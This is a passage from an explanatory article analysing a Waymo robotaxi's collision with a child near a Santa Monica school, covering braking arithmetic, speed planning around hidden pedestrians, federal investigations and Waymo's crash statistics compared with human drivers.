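| 17 mph | 5.9 m | 8 mph | 15 mph | 13.2 s |
| 15 mph | 4.8 m | Stops in time | 12 mph | 14.9 s |
| 10 mph | 2.6 m | Stops in time | Stops in time | 22.4 s |

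With 5 metres of warning, a car going 17 mph hits the girl at about 8 mph, and a car going 15 mph stops about 20 centimetres short of her. A difference of 2 mph matters this much because each metre of braking takes the same amount off the square of the speed. A car therefore loses most of its speed in the last metre or two of braking, and the slightly faster car hits the girl before its last metre.

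Waymo's three speeds also allow a rough estimate of how much sooner the robotaxi braked than the reference driver would have. If both brake at 8 m/s², slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes 3.2 metres, and slowing from 17 mph to 14 mph takes 1.2 metres. The reference driver therefore starts braking 2 metres, or about a quarter of a second, later. Given the robotaxi's delay of 0.3 seconds, the warning distance is 5.4 metres and the reference driver's delay is 0.56 seconds.

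The same human could have made up for that quarter of a second by driving more slowly. Approaching at 14 mph, they would have hit the girl at a little over 6 mph, much as the Waymo did. At 13 mph they would have stopped in time. So if Koopman's careful driver would have passed the queue at 13 mph or less, the Waymo did worse than that driver would have, and if the fair comparison is with someone doing 17, it did much better. (If the simulated human braked less hard than the robotaxi, their delay was shorter, and these speeds would change somewhat.)

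Koopman also writes that Waymo came very close to a fatal crash, but the arithmetic only partly supports this. If the child had appeared 2 metres ahead instead of 5, the car would have hit her at its full 17 mph, before its brakes took effect. A collision at that speed could badly injure a child but would usually not kill her.

The collision resembles the tunnel problem, with a child in the road and a car that can't stop, except that nobody was in the car to be sacrificed. In the 5-metre example, the impact comes about 0.8 seconds after the girl appears, and the delay takes up 0.3 seconds of that. In the remaining half-second, even a car that used all its grip for steering would move less than a metre sideways, and it would hit anything in its path without having braked. Steering left would have taken the car towards a queue of occupied cars, and steering right would have taken it towards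 the kerb the girl was running to. Braking hard was plainly correct, and no moral theory would have recommended a better choice.

The car's speed as it passed the Suburban determined her risk, and its planner had set that speed before the car detected her.

### The price of nine seconds

Driving 100 metres takes about 13 seconds at 17 mph and 22 seconds at 10 mph, so the extra caution adds 9 seconds. The Waymo was empty, so the slower speed would not have delayed any passengers, although it might have delayed drivers behind it.

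The US Department of Transportation values a traveller's hour at $13.30 and a prevented death at $9.4 million. At those values, 9 seconds of one person's time costs 3.4 cents, so slowing to 10 mph is worth it if it prevents one death in about 276 million passes. If a child hit at 8 mph has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, which is a guess, the car should slow down wherever a child runs out at that distance more than once in 276,000 passes. Counting injuries as well as deaths would justify slowing down for even rarer events. If the delay affected ten people instead of one, the threshold would rise to once in about 28,000 passes.

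Slowing from 17 to 15 mph adds less than 2 seconds and, with 5 metres of warning, prevents the collision just as well as slowing to 10 mph. Using the same prices, slowing to 15 mph is worthwhile if a child runs out at least once in about 1.4 million passes. Slowing further to 10 mph adds another 7.5 seconds and helps only if the child appears less than 5 metres ahead.

Children run out far more often outside a school at 8:30 in the morning than on the same street at midnight. A fixed limit of 10 mph past every parked vehicle would waste a lot of time, and 17 mph past a school queue may be too fast. Nobody seems to know the rates well enough to set a speed for each street, but a company could get much of the benefit of varying speed by using its maps alone. If Waymo had kept its cars at 15 mph for another 100 metres beyond each school zone during drop-off, each car would have lost under 2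 seconds.

### Planning for people the car can't detect

The simplest method is a strict one: never drive so fast that the car couldn't stop before the nearest place where a hidden person might step out. Solving the stopping distance for speed gives

v = −bρ + √(b²ρ² + 2bD)

With the same assumed values, the limit is just over 15 mph when the gap between two vehicles is 5 metres ahead, about 8 mph at 2 metres, and about 5 mph at 1 metre. It reaches zero when the bumper is level with the gap. A car that obeyed this limit could never pass a line of parked vehicles, so it would have the freezing robot's problem even if nobody was there.

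The rule becomes usable once it allows for the room between the car and the parked vehicles. Somebody who steps out has to cross that room first. If it is s metres wide and she moves at w metres a second, the car has s/w seconds, and to be at a standstill when she reaches its path, it can go no faster than

v = b(s/w − ρ)

| Sideways room | Limit if she walks (1.5 m/s) | Limit if she runs (3 m/s) |
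|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 6.6 mph | 0.6 mph |
| 1.5 m | 12.5 mph | 3.6 mph |

These limits apply to the worst moment, when she emerges level with the car's front. An extra half-metre of room nearly doubles the speed at which the car can safely pass a walking pedestrian. Moving over also lets the sensors cover more of the gap, though it brings the car closer to whoever is on the other side. The girl in Santa Monica was crossing "at a rapid pace", and a car that planned for running children would hardly move.

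Mobileye's rule, RSS, deals with this by letting the car assume a reasonable limit on what a hidden pedestrian will do. If engineers assume she walks, the car can pass at a practical speed. If a child then runs out and the car can't stop, the car isn't to blame under the rule. That may be a fair way to divide responsibility between adults, but children run, and the assumption that pedestrians walk is false at a school in the morning. The assumed speed needs to depend on the place and the hour, just as RSS already treats a residential road differently from a crossing with a red light.

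Planners that work with probabilities, such as *QuAD*, don't need a fixed assumption. Such a planner could assign a small probability that a person is in the space in front of a tall SUV, then raise it if there are children on the pavement, a crossing guard on the corner or people getting out of cars. The cost function would weigh this risk against delay as usual, and the car would slow down more at the school than at midnight. The hard part is getting the probabilities right, because recordings of ordinary driving contain very few children who run into the road.

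When a car slows down because a child might be hidden from view, there is nearly always no child. The slowdown is still correct, even though it looks like a false alarm, because the risk was real. If engineers count every slowdown that turns out to be unnecessary as a fault, they will tune the car to stop slowing down in these situations.

Tests of driving software can also miss the choice of speed. Theodoridis and colleagues, whose November 2026 benchmark inserted pedestrians and cars into real driving scenes, labelled a collision unavoidable if braking at up to 8 m/s² from the car's current speed could not prevent it. All such cases occurred when the object was only half a second away, and at that distance they made up 22 per cent of one set of scenes and 28 per cent of the other. The label is sensible in a test of reactions, because a model should not lose marks for a collision it could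 not prevent. But some of those collisions would have been avoidable if the car had already been going slower. Waymo's comparison with NIEON appears to have the same limitation.

Similar image editing could test whether a model anticipates danger. Researchers could edit a scene to add a tall SUV and a few children on the pavement, leave the road clear, and measure whether the model plans a lower speed than in the original. A second version with the SUV but no children would show whether the model slows for the children or for any large vehicle.

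### What the federal investigations may settle

Federal regulators are also investigating the issue Koopman raised. NHTSA opened the case on 28 January with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with children nearby. The agency will also examine whether Waymo's cars obey posted speed limits in and around school zones, and what this car did after the impact.

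NHTSA sent Waymo a long list of questions, including how the company maps school zones and sets the speed limit in them, how often its cars drive through them, and how the software detects children and groups of children. The agency also asked for video of the 30 seconds before contact, along with the car's speed, planned paths and predictions for other people. These records would show whether the car broke the 15 mph limit and whether the planner had allowed for anybody behind the Suburban. Waymo replied, but its answers are left blank in the public copy.

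Missy Cummings, who had criticised Waymo over the cat in San Francisco, told Axios that the company should release the video so people can see what the girl was doing before she emerged. The girl had got out on the far side of her own car and behind a tall SUV, so the video may not show much of her, but it would show how many other children were in view.

A Reuters report of 9 November 2026 in The Straits Times mentions NHTSA's investigation without giving an outcome. The NTSB has so far published only its preliminary report from March, which gives no probable cause. The board intends to issue safety recommendations, which could apply to every robotaxi company, but has not yet said whether 17 mph was too fast.

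## Waymo's crash record and the proof of safety

One collision like the one in Santa Monica can't show whether self-driving cars are safer than people overall. Researchers need to know how many crashes the cars have had and how many miles they have driven, and Waymo is the only American robotaxi company that publishes its driverless mileage in detail. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo estimates that people driving the same distance in the same places would have had 841 more injury crashes.

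### How Waymo counts crashes

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving their self-driving cars, and Waymo takes its count from those reports. It includes crashes regardless of who was at fault and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone inside or outside its car. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records also leave out vehicles that nothing touched.

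That last rule is fair to both sides, but it can hide harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a Waymo that a routing error sent onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025. The car wasn't qualified for freeways, so it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Apparently nothing touched the Waymo, so the crash would not count against it even if it had happened on an ordinary street.

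Waymo's researchers calculate the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the same counties, for passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. They weight each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there, since crowded districts have more crashes per mile. According to NHTSA, about 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so the researchers divide the reported injury crash rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent instead of 82. They do not correct the benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

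The researchers count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, while a Waymo that collides with a human-driven car adds only one vehicle to Waymo's total. The national rates are 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the national crash rate therefore makes Waymo look about 1.7 times as bad as it should.

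### Reductions by injury and type of crash

| Crashes to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
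| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The intervals follow from the rounded counts if crashes are independent and the human rates are exact. They don't account for uncertainty about the benchmark, such as whether 32 per cent is the right correction for San Francisco.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used the same method over 56.7 million miles in the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, and they too found the largest reduction at junctions. An earlier study by the same group, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes. The percentage has held steady since then while the mileage has grown 38-fold, but Waymo's own rate has risen from 0.41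 to 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The fleet has moved into other districts and the benchmark has changed with it, so the steady percentage depends heavily on how the benchmark is matched to the fleet's driving.

Rear-end crashes fell least, and they make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car can do little to stop another driver from running into the back of it. Understanding AI reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag, and found that in 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

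### Checks by outsiders

Waymo's staff led these studies, and the company earns more if the public believes them. The most useful check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would not have reported most of them to the police.

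That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with an interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often, though this figure is based on two crashes. Its rate of crashes involving cyclists was slightly higher than the human rate, but there were only three, so the difference could easily be chance.

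Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS's is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of this gap. Most of the rest is presumably because IIHS used the whole urban area, including suburbs, whereas Waymo gave more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. Waymo's approach is better in principle, but the weighting can't account for its cars' whole advantage over human drivers, because their latest San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 47 per cent lower than even the IIHS benchmark.

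Many Waymos also have nobody inside to get hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the share of crashes that injure someone. It was 66 per cent for human-driven vehicles and 28 per cent for driverless ones, but 44 per cent for driverless cars with people in them, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, and it makes the airbag figure safer to quote.

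Another weakness is that the companies write the descriptions. When Jang had a language model read them, it identified the self-driving car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was. The IIHS readers may have been misled in the same way. When Jang relied on the points of contact, driverless cars in the more serious rear-end crashes still hit the vehicle ahead only about once for every eight times they were hit from behind, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common.

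Insurance claims depend less on how a company describes its crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, which found that Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

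Other results are less favourable to self-driving cars in general. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, by Abdel-Aty and Ding, found that autonomous vehicles had fewer accidents than human-driven ones in most conditions, but about twice the odds of an accident when turning and five times the odds at dawn and dusk. The study mixed self-driving cars with cars that only assist a driver, so it is weak evidence about Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in San Francisco, Waymo crashed less often per mile than human Uber drivers, and Cruise far more often, so Waymo's record can't be used to judge other companies' cars.

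### Why Los Angeles has more crashes

Waymo's crash rate in Los Angeles County has fallen since 2024, although residents could reasonably conclude from the number of crashes that the cars were becoming more dangerous. Waymo reported 69 crashes there in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). It drove only 5 million driverless miles in the county in 2024, so it had about 14 crashes per million miles. It drove some 62 million in the next 18 months. The 405 crashes since the start of 2025 come to at most 6.5 per million miles, because the crash count covers about three months more than the mileage.

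Part of this fall may be due to a rule change in June 2025, when NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial damage. The change may also explain part of the fall in the newspaper's figure for Waymo as a whole, from about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Such changes have less effect on counts of injury crashes. Just over 80 per cent of this year's crashes in the county caused no apparent injury, and in 82 of the 186 the Waymo was standing still.

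### The rule of three

Deaths are so rare that even 271 million miles is barely enough to judge them. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was no deadlier than people. Suppose it kills λ people per mile on average, and the deaths are independent. The probability of no deaths in n miles is

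P(0) = e^(−λn)

If n miles pass without a death, any λ that would have made this less than 5 per cent likely can be ruled out with 95 per cent confidence. The highest rate that remains possible is found by setting e^(−λn) to 0.05, which gives

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. American drivers were then killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that it was no worse than average. To show that its death rate was 80 per cent lower than average, it would need to drive five times as far, nearly 1.4 billion miles, without a death.

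Waymo's cars drive over 4 million miles a week and, at that pace, passed 275 million miles in early July 2026. But people have died in crashes involving them.

| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | San Francisco | A crash involving an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles killed one person |
| 2025, later in the year | Arizona | A motorcyclist hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road |
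| 7 August 2026 | Dallas | A car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane |

Police gave the account of the Dallas crash, as reported in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The Los Angeles Times writes that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three crashes, but this is the newspaper's judgment, not an official finding. A fourth crash, in Los Angeles in late July, left a woman critically injured. Waymo said a car hit a pedestrian and then swerved into the Waymo vehicle (ABC7 San Francisco, *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California*, 2026).

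Waymo appears to have caused no deaths so far, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles at the end of June. That almost exactly equals RAND's figure for human drivers, but RAND's figure includes freeways and every road death, whoever caused it. A fairer comparison counts every fatal crash for both Waymo and human drivers. In the cities and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo would have been in six fatal crashes over its 271.3 million miles. It was in two, not counting the later Dallas crash. If Waymo were as deadly as human drivers, it would have had two or fewer by luck about 6 per cent of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent standard for statistical significance.

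So the record suggests fewer deaths but doesn't prove it, and Waymo publishes no separate death rate because it considers its mileage too small. The 95 per cent fall in serious-injury crashes doesn't mean that deaths fell by 95 per cent. By Waymo's definition, two of its three crashes in that category should be the fatal ones in San Francisco and Arizona. Two deaths instead of six is a fall of about two-thirds, but the interval runs from a 96 per cent reduction to a 21 per cent increase.

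The miles also come from many versions of the software. Mobileye's engineers argued in 2017 that testing would have to start again after every change, and on that strict view no version has driven far enough to establish anything about deaths. Waymo supplements its road miles with simulation. When it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

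### Whether to wait for better cars

If proving that the cars are safe takes hundreds of millions of miles, somebody has to allow them on the road before the proof exists. In a second RAND study, published in 2017, Kalra and David Groves argued that waiting until the cars are nearly perfect would lead to more deaths than releasing them once they are slightly better than human drivers. According to Abdel-Aty and Ding, the study found that cars only 10 per cent safer than the average driver could prevent about 600,000 American deaths over 35 years.

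A simpler calculation shows that the argument for releasing self-driving cars early depends on whether doing so delays better ones. About 42,000 people die on American roads each year. If self-driving cars did a tenth of the driving and were 10 per cent safer, they would save 420 lives a year, or 4,200 in a decade. Cars that were 90 per cent safer would save 3,780 a year with the same share of traffic. Waiting a decade for the better cars would therefore mean 4,200 more deaths, unless early release delayed the better cars. A delay of 13 months would cancel the gain. A delay that long is quite possible if a company releases its cars carelessly. Cruise withdrew its whole driverless fleet after the crash in San Francisco and never recovered.

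The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin (2026) blames public attitudes for much of the delay. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, he points out that about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes with human drivers, and that such deaths made no news on the day Waymos stalled in San Francisco's power cut. He argues that nearly all drivers think they are better than average, so they compare the machine with an idealised version of themselves. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, makes a similar complaint in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*.

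Some drivers are better than average, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. But if Waymo's figures are right, even a person with half the average rate of injury crashes would cut their risk of one by 64 per cent by switching to a Waymo. Only someone whose rate is more than 82 per cent below average would be safer driving themselves. Slotkin is less convincing about the power cut. He writes that no one was injured, but according to the city's records, an ambulance stuck behind a stalled Waymo arrived 40 minutes late. Crash statistics don't include that kind of harm, or cases where a car passes a school bus without hitting a child.

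Critics of the RAND argument also object that an average can fall while some people's risk rises. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all have far fewer injury crashes with Waymo's cars than with human drivers, which partly answers this objection. But the company publishes no separate figures for children or road workers, and its comparison excludes the freeways where its cars drove into construction zones. Any extra traffic would also reduce the benefit. If every mile people now drive became two Waymo miles, because of empty trips between passengers, injury crashes would fall by 64 per cent instead of 82.

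A software fault raises a different worry, because every car in the fleet has it at once. The update that made Waymos pass school buses affected the company's cars in both Austin and Atlanta. Suppose a new release caused one death per 2 million miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would kill about two people in the first week, and this could not have been predicted from its good record with earlier releases. Installing the release on a twentieth of the cars first would reduce the expected deaths that week to 0.1, but the fault would take longer to show up. A correction also reaches every car, whereas human drivers rarely learn from one another's crashes.

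The record also covers a limited range of driving conditions. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on city streets mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). In the IIHS sample, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. None of Waymo's cities in the comparison gets much snow. Matthew Raifman, who studies self-driving cars at Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that the cars are likely quite a bit safer than people in most conditions, but only where companies are allowed to run them today.

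These objections justify caution when a company enters a new city or starts driving on a new kind of road, but they don't justify taking Waymos off the streets where they have a good record, since humans would then do more of the driving. A company can judge its safety there from airbag crashes, without waiting for deaths. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 1.6 airbag crashes per million miles, so by the rule of three, a company with none in its first 1.9 million miles could show that it had a lower rate. The same test for fatal crashes would take about 70 times as many miles.
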